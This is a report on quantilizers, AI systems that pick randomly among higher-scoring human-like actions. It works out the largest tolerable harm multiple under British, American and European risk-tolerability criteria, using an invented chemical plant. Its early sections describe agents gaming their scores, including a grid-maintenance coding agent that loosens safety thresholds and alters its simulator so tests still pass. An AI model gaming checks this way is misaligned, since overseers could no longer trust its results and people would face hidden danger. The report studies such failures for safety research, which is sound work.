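# How much more harm than a human: risk tolerability criteria for AI systems bounded by human behaviour

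## The harm multiple and why someone has to choose it

A quantilizer is a proposed AI system that picks at random from the higher-scoring actions a human might have taken in its place, whereas a conventional design would take the highest-scoring action available. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the design in a 2016 paper and proved that the system's expected harm is at most a known multiple of the harm humans would cause in the same position. Whoever builds the system sets that multiple, and the proof holds equally well whether it is 2, 10 or 1,000.

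Regulators of dangerous industries have faced a similar question for decades. They have had to decide what rate of deaths to tolerate from nuclear power stations, chemical works, railways, aircraft and roads, and why. Combined with a figure for the harm that humans do, such a limit gives the largest permissible multiple for a system like the quantilizer. Some of the reasoning behind these limits applies to AI better than the rest. The reasoning is hardest to apply to rare, very severe accidents.

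### A random draw from the better human choices

Designers usually steer an AI system with a score that measures how good an action is, but they can rarely include everything they care about in it. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Milder cases have already occurred in experiments. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to score best in a boat-racing game by travelling in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without completing the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over.

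*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal argument that the problem grows with the ability of the system. It proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would do little damage, because getting such changes accepted takes competence. The theorem makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome,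 or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives the agent no information about the others. The result is more useful as an account of how things go wrong than as an estimate of how often they will.

Suppose an AI system has to decide how to run a chemical plant for the coming year. An action is a complete operating policy, including temperatures, alarm settings and maintenance intervals. The score is expected profit, which leaves out the danger to people living nearby. A quantilizer also needs a base distribution, which lists the possible policies and the probability that human controllers would choose each one. The system ranks the policies by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one of the remaining policies at random in proportion to the human probabilities. The fraction is measured by probability rather than by number of policies, so a policy that humans are likely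 to choose takes up more of it than one they would rarely choose.

With q = 0.01 the system draws from the best-scoring 1 per cent of human choices, and with q = 1 it imitates the humans. As q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser, but only over policies a human might have chosen.

### Why harm can rise at most M-fold

Suppose human controllers are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 policies, exactly one of which would lead to a fatal explosion. They then choose the fatal policy with probability 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the 100 highest-scoring policies and picks one at random. If the fatal policy is among them, its probability rises tenfold, to 1 in 100, but no further, however high it scores; otherwise, its probability falls to zero. A maximiser would choose the fatal policy with certainty if it scored best, which is a thousandfold increase over the human probability.

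The general proof takes only a few lines. Let D(a) be the probability that humans choose action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. For actions above the cut-off, Q(a) = D(a)/q, because the system keeps a fraction q of the total probability and has to scale it back up to one. For actions below the cut-off, Q(a) = 0. An action that straddles the cut-off receives whatever probability is left over, and this is never more than D(a)/q. So for every action:

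Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let h(a) be the expected harm from action a, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the right side is 1/q times the expected harm from humans. The number M = 1/q is the harm multiple. Drawing from the top tenth of human choices gives M = 10, and drawing from the top hundredth gives M = 100.

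This holds even if nobody knows the function h, which is the attraction of the design. Harm can mean deaths or money. It can also mean the yearly frequency of any class of accident, such as those that kill at least 50 people, or the chance that a particular resident dies. Under the inequality, that frequency or chance rises at most M-fold.

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms. A designer who cannot know which harm function is correct may want expected harm to stay within M times the human level for every possible one. A rule that gives any action more than M times its human probability fails this test, because that action might account for all of the harm. Every action's probability must therefore be capped at M times its human probability. Under that cap, the designer gets the highest expected score by raising the best-scoring action's probability to its limit,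 then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The result is a quantilizer. It follows, as Carey points out, that when the actions form a continuum, a rule that blends a score with a reward for imitating people and settles on a single action has no upper limit on its losses.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The inequality covers only harm. People usually care about harm and benefit together, and Carey found that the guarantee is more fragile when both count. In Carey's version of the problem, an action's true performance is its score plus a hidden part that the designer failed to write down. The designer knows only that, averaged over human choices, the hidden part is no worse than −k. If the hidden part can never be positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. If actions can also carry hidden benefits of up to c, the guarantee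 drops by a further c(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.01, the two deductions are 100k and 99c, so even modest hidden benefits can make the guarantee useless.

If hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If only the costs are limited, the best guarantee comes from either the maximiser or the imitator, never from a quantilizer in between.

The reason is that benefits can conceal harms in an average. Suppose half of the policies that humans choose save ten lives each, and the other half cause ten deaths each. The average net harm is then zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will cause ten deaths every time, which exceeds any multiple of that average. MIRI's announcement lists a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

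Counting harm gross, without subtracting benefits, avoids this problem. Deaths in accidents at a plant are a gross count, so the M-fold ceiling holds for them whatever else the policies do. However, the guarantee doesn't cover lost benefits. For example, human controllers might phone the fire brigade when they see smoke at the depot next door, and a system that never did so could still be within its ceiling.

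Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from the real aim. A car in a valley had to reach a finishing line but was scored on how far to the right it was. A one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was scored on how far it leaned. A pinball game used its ordinary score, but the real aim also included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. In all three tasks, a conventional learning agent gamed the score and did badly on the real aim, while the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, one of the two tasks where quantilizers did worse than imitation.

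Carey also warns that a trained quantilizer sees only a sample of human behaviour and only approximates the filtered distribution, so it may do worse than the theorem allows. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this work first appeared, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. M is strictly a property of the ideal system, so an engineer who relied on it would have to show that the real system came close enough to the ideal.

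### A ceiling and not a forecast

M is an upper bound, so M = 100 is not a prediction that the system will be a hundred times as dangerous as a human. Let s be the share of expected human harm that comes from the top-scoring fraction q of choices. The quantilizer keeps only those choices and scales their probabilities up by 1/q, so its actual multiple is s/q, or s times M.

With M = 100, if danger is unrelated to the score, the top 1 per cent of choices carries a share s of 1 per cent of the harm, and the system is exactly as dangerous as the humans. If the best-scoring policies are also the careful ones, s may be close to zero and the system is safer than the humans. The multiple reaches 100 only if all the harm that humans might do lies in the top 1 per cent.

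For a chemical plant, one could argue that s is high or that it is low. Profit rewards higher throughput and longer gaps between maintenance, which would push s up. Small leaks and unplanned shutdowns cost money, which would push it down, at least for minor accidents. The score offers much less protection against an accident that kills the neighbours, because it leaves out harm to them, so s could well differ between minor and major accidents at the same site. An operator with good evidence about s could defend a figure far below M, but the whole case for the quantilizer is that it gives protection where such evidence is missing. A regulator who permits M = 100 on the basis of the theorem alone has to be willing to accept a hundredfold increase, even if one is unlikely.

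M also limits harm only on average over the random draw. In the example with 1,000 policies, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking the fatal one. If it picks that policy, the plant runs on it for the year, and the tenfold limit does not apply to the resulting damage.

### What the theory leaves open

Lowering q raises both the expected score and the ceiling on harm. If humans cause an expected harm of c a year, the ceiling is c/q, so a designer who has settled on an acceptable level of harm, r, can set q = c/r and M = r/c. We can measure c, but r is a judgement about what people should have to put up with and can't be derived from any theorem about quantilizers. Leaving that choice to trial and error carries some danger, because a higher M will tend to improve scores and look safe until an accident happens.

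More recent work has not closed the gap. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when the designer can convey only a little about what people want, some suitable score, combined with some degree of constraint on the agent, beats the best the designer could do without information. Their constraint is a penalty for straying from a base distribution, which is softer than the quantilizer's cap. The result is encouraging for limited optimisation in general, but it proves only that a suitable degree of constraint exists and gives no method for finding it in a given case.

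*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards automating the choice. Its method starts with a policy already known to be safe and a new policy trained for performance. It caps the ratio between the probabilities that the two assign to any action, much as a quantilizer does, and then rescales the probabilities. To choose the cap, it reweights records of the safe policy's performance to estimate the risk under progressively looser caps, stopping before the estimate exceeds a tolerance α. The deployed policy's expected loss then stays at or near α, with a margin that depends on how much the chosen cap would shift if one record changed.

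The method works out the ratio, and the user supplies the risk tolerance, α. This choice was not difficult in the experiments. In one of them, a language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of molecular design. Tolerances above 0.6 gave the best results, and a failure only wasted an evaluation. Fatal accidents are harder to deal with. The method adds one imaginary worst-case observation to the records as a precaution, so certifying a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 would take at least about 100,000 plant-years without an accident. Even so, Prinster and colleagues have helped by letting users choose a level of risk instead of a ratio between two probability distributions. Such a ratio means little to most people, whereas legislators, engineers and the public have long argued about levels of risk.

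### How British regulators sort risks

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, set out its side of that argument in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a guide to how it makes decisions. The guide defines a hazard as something with the potential to do harm, such as a tank of flammable liquid, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a specified way. A statement of risk therefore needs both a frequency and a severity. One death every year and a thousand deaths in one accident every thousand years have the same average, but few people would regard them as the same risk.

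With a harm multiple of M, a quantilizer can make accidents of any given severity up to M times as frequent as they are under humans. It cannot cause a kind of accident that no human policy could have caused, but it does not make the worst human accidents any less severe.

HSE sorts risks into three regions, using a framework it first developed for nuclear power stations and published in 1988. Risks in the unacceptable region are ruled out whatever their benefits, unless the operator can reduce them or the circumstances are exceptional. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are comparable to risks people treat as trivial in daily life. The regulator does not usually ask for further precautions against these, but the operator must still take any that are reasonably practicable. The tolerable region lies between the two. People put up with these risks for a benefit, such as employment or electricity,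 provided that someone has assessed the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and reviews it periodically. HSE distinguishes tolerable from acceptable. Tolerability means "a willingness by society as a whole to live with a risk", and some of the people exposed may well object.

These regions are based on three kinds of criterion. An equity-based criterion rests on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, and it usually sets a fixed limit on anyone's risk. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls, whatever the circumstances. HSE thinks none of them works everywhere by itself. Fixed limits tend to push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper bound on risk. Requiring the best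 technology would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. The framework therefore uses all three, with equity dominant in the unacceptable region, utility dominant in the other two, and technology in a supporting role throughout.

Each criterion treats the harm multiple differently. An equity-based criterion limits the frequency of some harm to L, so if humans cause that harm with frequency f, M can be at most L/f. The largest allowed multiple therefore varies by site, and a plant with a better human record could be allowed a larger one. A utility-based criterion would let M rise as long as the extra benefit was worth the extra harm, with no other limit. A technology-based criterion is awkward to apply. Pure imitation, with M = 1, always has the strongest safety guarantee, so a literal reading would forbid any higher multiple and remove the reason for using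 a quantilizer.

HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk at all, however unlikely they are. Searching for a multiple is pointless for such a hazard, because if no frequency above zero is low enough, even the human baseline (M = 1) is too high.

HSE gives numerical boundaries only for risks of death, and describes them as guidelines to be applied with common sense. It adds that the boundaries vary with time and place, and that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war.

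### An invented plant

This report compares the criteria by applying them to one set of invented figures for the chemical plant. Once a year a quantilizer picks an operating policy in place of the human controllers, so the yearly frequency of any accident rises at most M-fold. (A system that made a fresh draw at every step could exceed this limit because the factors may multiply, so two draws with M = 8 could together raise some harm 64-fold.) Every accident kills exactly 1, 10, 50 or 1,000 people. The example ignores all other sources of danger, such as earthquakes or neighbouring sites.

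| Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more, under humans | Yearly frequency of accidents killing exactly N | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0009 |
| 50 | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 (2 × 10⁻⁶) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0020 |
| All | | | 0.0042 |

The second column is cumulative, like the frequency–number (FN) curves used by safety engineers, so an accident that kills 50 people also counts in the rows for 10 and for 1. Subtracting each value in that column from the one above gives the third column, and multiplying the third column by the number of deaths gives the last. Under human control, the plant kills an average of 0.0042 people a year, or about one every 240 years. Almost half of that average comes from the accident that kills 1,000, which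 is so rare that nobody working at the plant should expect to see it.

With M = 10, the ceiling on expected deaths is 0.042 a year, and the largest accident could happen as often as once in 50,000 years. With M = 100, the ceiling is 0.42 deaths a year, and the largest accident could happen as often as once in 5,000 years. An accident with at least one death could then happen as often as once in ten years, compared with once in a thousand years under humans.

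The last figure is the yearly probability that the resident most exposed to the plant will die in an accident there. It is 2 in a million (2 × 10⁻⁶) while humans are in charge, and with M = 100 it could rise to 2 in 10,000.

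## Limits on the risk to any one person

The figure of 2 in a million for the most exposed resident is an individual risk, the yearly probability that an activity kills a given person. To calculate it, an analyst lists everything at the plant that could kill that person, estimates the probability of death from each, and adds the probabilities. The result doesn't depend on how many other people die, so an accident that kills one person and an accident that kills more than 100 can carry the same individual risk, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

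Regulators limit the risk to any one person because the people who bear a danger are often not the people who benefit from it. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) gives the example of a dam, which endangers those living nearby while people further away share the benefits. If regulators considered only total harm and benefit, a large enough benefit to many people could justify any danger to a few. The limit prevents this by giving everyone a right to a minimum level of protection, however much others would benefit.

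This argument supports having a limit, but not any particular number. HSE based its numbers on the risks people already lived with. It set the limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, because this was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, faced more. For members of the public, HSE thought the limit should be at least ten times stricter, and chose 1 in 10,000, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It put the edge of the broadly acceptable region at 1 in a million for both groups.

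HSE kept all three figures in its 2001 guide. It defended the lowest, 1 in a million a year, as very small compared with the background risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. Some activities at this level of risk also save lives. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but it powers lighting, heating and life-support machines.

The comparison works less well for the upper limit. Old age accounts for much of the background risk, and HSE put a 20-year-old man's chance of dying within a year at 1 in 1,100. A further 1 in 10,000 would raise that by 11 per cent, whereas 1 in a million would raise it by only 0.1 per cent. Both upper limits are also based on the risks that miners and drivers put up with, which are weak evidence of how much protection someone living near a chemical plant is owed.

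HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and most British industries do much better. In *Risk Criteria*, a paper on the oil, gas and chemical industries, Lewis (2007) calls them rather lenient. A person would have to make 116 hang-gliding flights or 200 scuba dives in a year to reach a risk of 1 in 1,000, and companies often design new sites to targets up to ten times stricter. However, an AI system with a high harm multiple, M, could raise the risk from its usual level to the limit.

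### Dividing the limit by the human baseline

The ceiling on M is again L/f, where f is now the highest risk to any one resident under human control. The formula holds even if a different resident is most at risk from a quantilizer, because every resident's risk rises at most M-fold, so the highest can be at most M times the highest today.

At the plant, f is 2 in a million, so the public limit of 1 in 10,000 allows M up to 50. The human controllers already exceed the broadly acceptable line of 1 in a million. Meeting that line would require M to be at most 0.5, which no quantilizer can guarantee, since even pure imitation has M = 1.

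Two stricter British figures lie in between. A public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because it judged that they could broadly achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general. HSE also advises against most new housing near chemical plants where the individual risk exceeds 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000. It is stricter here because refusing permission for new houses costs less than altering an existing site. Under either standard, the plant could have M up to 5. With M = 50, the risk could be just tolerable for people already living beside the plant but high enough for HSE to advise against most new housing there.

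The same division can be done for real industries. The table uses HSE's published fatality rates for workers in 1999/2000 and for public deaths from gas over the five years to 1998/9.

| Activity | Yearly risk of death | Upper limit | Limit divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, forestry and related work | 1 in 12,984 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 |
| Mining and quarrying | 1 in 14,564 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 |
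| Construction | 1 in 21,438 | 1 in 1,000 | 21 |
| Services | 1 in 388,565 | 1 in 1,000 | 389 |
| Public use of gas | 1 in 1,510,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 151 |

A multiple of 20 would be too high for farming, just low enough for construction and far below the ceiling for services. The tolerable multiple depends on the human activity, and is smaller for riskier activities. These figures are averages over whole industries, but the limit applies to each individual. For a group of workers already at the limit of 1 in 1,000, M could be no more than 1.

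Oddly, the safest activities could deteriorate the most, because the limit applies to the level of risk and not to the change in it. A service company could in principle let its workers' risk rise almost 400-fold without breaching the limit, although this would conflict with the separate duty to keep reducing risk.

Any error in the baseline also produces an error in the largest permissible multiple. HSE judged that good design could limit the effect of human error and faults that designers had overlooked on the probability of a large nuclear release to less than a factor of ten. If the true risk to the resident were ten times the estimate, the largest permissible multiple would be 5, and a plant running with M = 50 could expose the resident to a risk of 1 in 1,000.

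### Several dangers to the same person

HSE's public limit applies to each large plant separately. Someone living near ten plants, each at the limit, would face a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is the limit for workers. This is hard to reconcile with a right to a minimum of protection, because the number of companies creating the danger makes no difference to the victim. Stanley and colleagues define individual risk as the total from all the hazards a person faces, at work and at home, so these hazards have to share one limit.

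Safety engineers often divide the limit on the risk to any one person by ten to set a limit for a single accident scenario. They assume, as a rule of thumb, that a site may have about ten similar scenarios. Stanley and colleagues accept that this assumption will often be wrong, but think it is good enough given how inaccurate risk assessments generally are.

The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) describes a more explicit system for radiation protection. British law limits a member of the public to 1 millisievert (a unit of radiation dose) a year, and official advice is to allow no single planned source more than 0.3 millisieverts of that. Three sources could use their full shares without exceeding the limit, but four could not. If a chemical plant were likewise allowed only three-tenths of the public limit, M would fall from 50 to 15, and if it were allowed only a tenth,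 M would fall to 5.

For several sources with baselines f₁, f₂ and so on, and multiples M₁, M₂ and so on, the condition is:

M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + ... ≤ L

Suppose ten identical plants surround the same resident, each with a baseline risk of 2 in a million. If all ten install quantilizers with the same multiple, M can be at most 5. If only one does so, the other nine contribute 18 in a million, which leaves 82 in a million for the first, so its M could be as high as 41. None of the others could then go above the human level. Unless a regulator fixes the shares in advance, the first company to apply gets nearly all of the allowance.

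The regulator can't fix the shares without knowing how many sources there will be. In 1988 HSE proposed a limit on the accident risk from a whole programme of nuclear reactors. In the 1992 revision, HSE still thought there must be some maximum number of reactors but could not say what it was, because nobody knew the risks of future designs and governments would approve stations one at a time. It settled for a limit on each plant. The problem is likely to be worse for AI systems, which are much easier to copy than reactors.

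### A small risk to very many people

Sharing the limit among sources protects each person from their combined risk, but one source can still kill many people if it endangers enough of them. If all 8 billion people in the world used a product that killed each user with a probability of 1 in 100 million a year while humans made the decisions about it, it would kill about 80 people a year. The broadly acceptable line would let a quantilizer take over with M = 100, which could raise the toll to 8,000 deaths a year. The public limit would allow M = 10,000 and up to 800,000 deaths a year, and even that would not infringe anyone's individual rights as the limits define them.

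The limits also treat 8,000 separate deaths every year the same as a 1 in a million chance each year of an accident that kills everyone on Earth. Each person's risk is 1 in a million in both cases, so both would count as broadly acceptable. Limits on individual risk therefore can't be the only protection against extreme accidents.

HSE acknowledges that individual risk does not adequately measure total risk, because the number of people matters too. Its later guide adds that the total risk across a population may be unacceptable even when the average risk to each person is low, as public response to a railway disaster can show. The same problem arises on a smaller scale at the plant. With M = 50, the most exposed resident would be just at the public limit, yet an accident with at least one death could happen as often as once in 20 years, and the accident that kills 1,000 as often as once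 in 10,000 years.

### Whether any risk is too small to count

Another problem with the broadly acceptable line is that it seems to treat some chances of killing people as negligible. Adler (2007), an American law professor, argues in *Why De Minimis?* that no major moral theory supports such thresholds for a decision-maker with unlimited time and ability to think. American regulators use such thresholds widely. For instance, the Environmental Protection Agency does not require the clean-up of an abandoned waste site if it adds less than 1 in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Spread over 70 years, that is about 1 in 70 million a year, so the British broadly acceptable line is about 70 times more lenient.

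Adler starts with theories that judge a policy by its expected effect on people's welfare. If a policy leads to a disaster with probability p, its expected value is:

p × (value with the disaster) + (1 − p) × (value without it)

As p falls, the disaster gets proportionately less weight, but its weight never suddenly drops to zero. The same holds if the aim is to promote health rather than welfare.

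Theories based on rights must explain why people may drive to work, since a right against every slight risk would forbid it. Adler argues that driving is permissible because of its benefits, not because the risk is small, so these theories do not need a threshold to permit it. Suppose someone, for a thrill, sets off a device with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding beside you, and it kills you. That person has surely wronged you, although the risk was far below any usual threshold.

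On this view, a better rule would permit a risk only when its benefits exceed the expected harm by some large factor. Adler describes a polluting process that saves $70 million a year but causes ten deaths, which at $6 million each amount to $60 million of harm. A ratio of 7 to 6 is too low to justify killing people. If the risk fell 100-fold, the process might become permissible. If the savings also fell 100-fold, the ratio would return to 7 to 6, and the process would be wrong again despite the very low risk.

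Adler also considers social-contract theories, which hold that the right rules are those people would agree to under suitable conditions. If these people maximise their expected welfare, the first argument applies to them. If they are as cautious as John Rawls supposed, they choose the option with the best worst case, so they have to consider every possible disaster, however improbable.

The only defence Adler takes seriously is that analysis takes time and money. A regulator could check individual risk first and do a full study only if that risk exceeds the threshold. This may well do more good overall, but we have no good way to work out which thresholds are worth having. To find out whether skipping the full study is a good idea in a given case, the regulator would have to do the study, which would save no time or money.

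Regulators reply that they have to stop asking for improvements at some point. HSE says that below a risk of 1 in a million, it would not be reasonable to consider further improvements that cost money. The UK government review argues that Britain's nuclear industry lacks an effective stopping point. The regulator's objective for members of the public near a nuclear site is 0.02 millisieverts a year, which corresponds to a 1 in a million risk of death. The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Inspectors are supposed to use the objective as a guide to when they can stop asking for more, but both operators and inspectors have come to treat it as a target, which adds to costs with no meaningful gain in safety. The review calls on the government to direct regulators to treat risks at or below the broadly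 acceptable level as low enough unless there are strong reasons not to.

The review also cites the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which warns against adding up deaths from very low doses of radiation because the effects of such doses are so uncertain. That is a good reason for caution about radiation, but it does not apply to the plant, where an explosion would certainly kill people and only its frequency is in doubt.

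The government told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that an independent panel would examine how the nuclear industry interprets the tolerability framework. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has since consulted on new safety principles and expects the final version in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). Any change to the framework's boundaries would change the permissible multiple in proportion. For example, if the broadly acceptable boundary moved to 1 in 100,000, the plant's multiple would rise from 0.5 to 5.

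Adler's argument and the regulators' reply are compatible if regulators use the threshold only to decide where to spend effort. This defence is weaker when more people are at risk. If 1,000 residents each face a risk of 1 in a million a year, the expected toll is one death in 1,000 years, and a detailed study could easily cost more than it was worth. If 8 billion people face the same individual risk, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year, and the cost of a study does not justify skipping it.

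## Criteria that compare a new system with the risk it replaces or adds to

Some criteria compare a new system with existing risks, whereas a fixed limit on individual risk ignores how dangerous an activity was before. Some of these comparative criteria let the system add a small percentage to the risks people already face. Others require it to be at least as safe as what it replaces, which amounts to a maximum harm multiple (M) of 1.

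The right comparison depends on what would happen without the system. If human controllers would otherwise keep running the chemical plant, a quantilizer replaces their risk with its own. The most exposed resident's yearly risk is f = 2 in a million under the human controllers and at most M × f under the quantilizer, so the marginal risk, which is the risk the system adds relative to the comparison case, is at most (M − 1) × f. If the company would never have built the plant without the quantilizer, the comparison case is no plant, and the full risk of up to M × f is marginal. With M = 3, the marginal risk could be up to 4 in a million at an existing plant and up to 6 in a million at a new one.

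Suppose a rule allows a system to add at most L to anyone's yearly risk. M can then be at most L/f at a new plant and 1 + L/f at an existing one, where the resident already bears the risk from the humans. The two limits differ by 1, which hardly matters when L/f is 50 but matters a great deal when L/f is below 1.

### The American nuclear safety goals

The best-known limit on added risk comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its philosophy of reactor safety. The NRC's official history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), follows the drafts of the safety goal policy up to the final version of 1986. That policy has two general goals. The first is that nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health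 of any individual. The second is that its risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

The NRC quantified the goal for individuals. For an average person living within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. A parallel objective limits the cancer risk from the plant for people within ten miles to 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

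White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, explains that the NRC put an American's chance of dying in an accident at 5 in 10,000 a year, so the objective, 0.1 per cent of that, is 5 in 10 million (5 × 10⁻⁷). The NRC's figure dates from the mid-1970s, when car crashes caused about half of these deaths. It still held in 2016, but by 2022 the rate had risen to 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. Using the newer rate would raise the objective to 6.8 in 10 million. White doubts that overdoses should count, since the policy refers to accidents to which Americans are "generally exposed".

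At a new chemical plant, the original objective gives M = 0.25. Even human controllers would exceed the objective fourfold, so no quantilizer could guarantee to meet it. At an existing plant, where only the increase in risk counts, M could be 1.25, and the system could draw from the best-scoring 80 per cent of human choices. Both figures are slightly too strict, because the objective protects the average neighbour, while 2 in a million is the risk to the most exposed neighbour. If the average neighbour's risk were half as high, M for a new plant would double to 0.5.

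The Commission chose 0.1 per cent as a matter of judgement. It thought this low enough that people living or working near a reactor would have "no special concern" about the risk, and added that a risk above 0.1 per cent would not necessarily be significant. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, had proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the most exposed person. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the power companies' research arm, had proposed an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000, which Starr equated with the risks of routine living. At a new chemical plant, these two limits would allow M = 5 and M = 50. The largest of the three multiples is 200 times the smallest, although all three proposals were made within about two years of each other.

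A limit set as a percentage of other dangers also changes when those dangers change. More overdoses would loosen the nuclear objective by about a third, although they have no bearing on how much risk a reactor's neighbours should have to accept. The limit would also vary between places if each applied the rule to its own death rate. In 2022 cancer killed 1.78 people per 1,000 in Mississippi and 1.16 per 1,000 in Utah. Under the 0.1 per cent rule, a reactor in Mississippi could therefore impose about 50 per cent more cancer risk than one in Utah, and the people already in more danger would get less protection.

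The NRC has never turned the objectives into limits. In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2000), then the agency's executive director for operations, describes them as something to strive for. Staff use them to judge how far to go when proposing safety improvements, but not to decide on individual licences. The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had suggested adding an upper limit that would trigger immediate action, but Travers recommended no change. The objectives therefore work much like HSE's broadly acceptable line, which is only twice as high, and an M of 0.25 marks the point at which a regulator could stop asking for further safety improvements.

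The question came up again when the NRC wrote Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new types of reactor. Early drafts required applicants to meet the health objectives, but the commissioners rejected this. The final rule, which is optional for applicants, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. During the public consultation, one commenter asked the NRC to include the health objectives in the rule, and another asked for specific numbers for acceptable risk. The NRC (2026) declined, replying that the objectives are one acceptable approach and applicants may propose others.

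The goal for society includes a different comparison, between a nuclear plant and the coal or gas plant that would otherwise supply the electricity. The advisory committee had tried to quantify this in 1980. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large power station generates in a year. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed rejecting anything above 10 delayed cancer deaths and aiming for fewer than 2. The upper limit is therefore between 0.05 and 1 times the deaths from coal, depending on the estimate used for coal, and the target is between 0.01 and 0.2 times. The 1986 policy kept the comparison but gave no figure for it. In 1985 the committee had pointed out that even the cancer objective, which covers a whole population, is really a limit on individual risk because it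 does not account for how many people are affected.

### Five per cent of the lowest natural death rate

The European rail safety standard EN 50126 includes a criterion called minimum endogenous mortality. Endogenous means arising from within, so the criterion compares technical risks with natural ones. In developed countries the death rate is lowest between the ages of about 5 and 15, and the standard puts it at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may add about 5 per cent to that, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

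Because the comparison uses children, it excludes deaths from old age, which HSE's background figure includes. The usual defence of the 5 per cent limit is that a person may be exposed to about twenty technical systems at once. Twenty systems at that limit would together add a risk of 2 in 10,000 and double a child's chance of dying that year, so the rule is not especially cautious.

The figure of 2 in 10,000 is also out of date, because children of that age in western Europe now die at roughly half that rate or less. Recalculating would lower the limit to about 5 in a million. Better medicine for children would therefore tighten this criterion, whereas the American one loosened because overdoses increased.

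| Limit on added risk | Yearly risk allowed | Largest M at a new plant | Largest M at an existing plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear objective | 5 in 10 million | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| The same, with 2022 accident data | 6.8 in 10 million | 0.34 | 1.34 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 6 |
| The same, with half the death rate | 5 in a million | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The limit of 1 in 100,000 matches both HSE's benchmark for new nuclear stations and its threshold for new housing near chemical plants. This is mildly reassuring, but people tend to choose round numbers when they set limits, and powers of ten are so far apart that some limits are likely to match by chance.

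The added risk allowed in the last column can accumulate over successive upgrades. If each upgrade may add 1 in 100,000 to the risk from the previous version, ten upgrades can add 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit for the public. Each upgrade therefore has to be compared with the original human controllers.

### At least as safe as before

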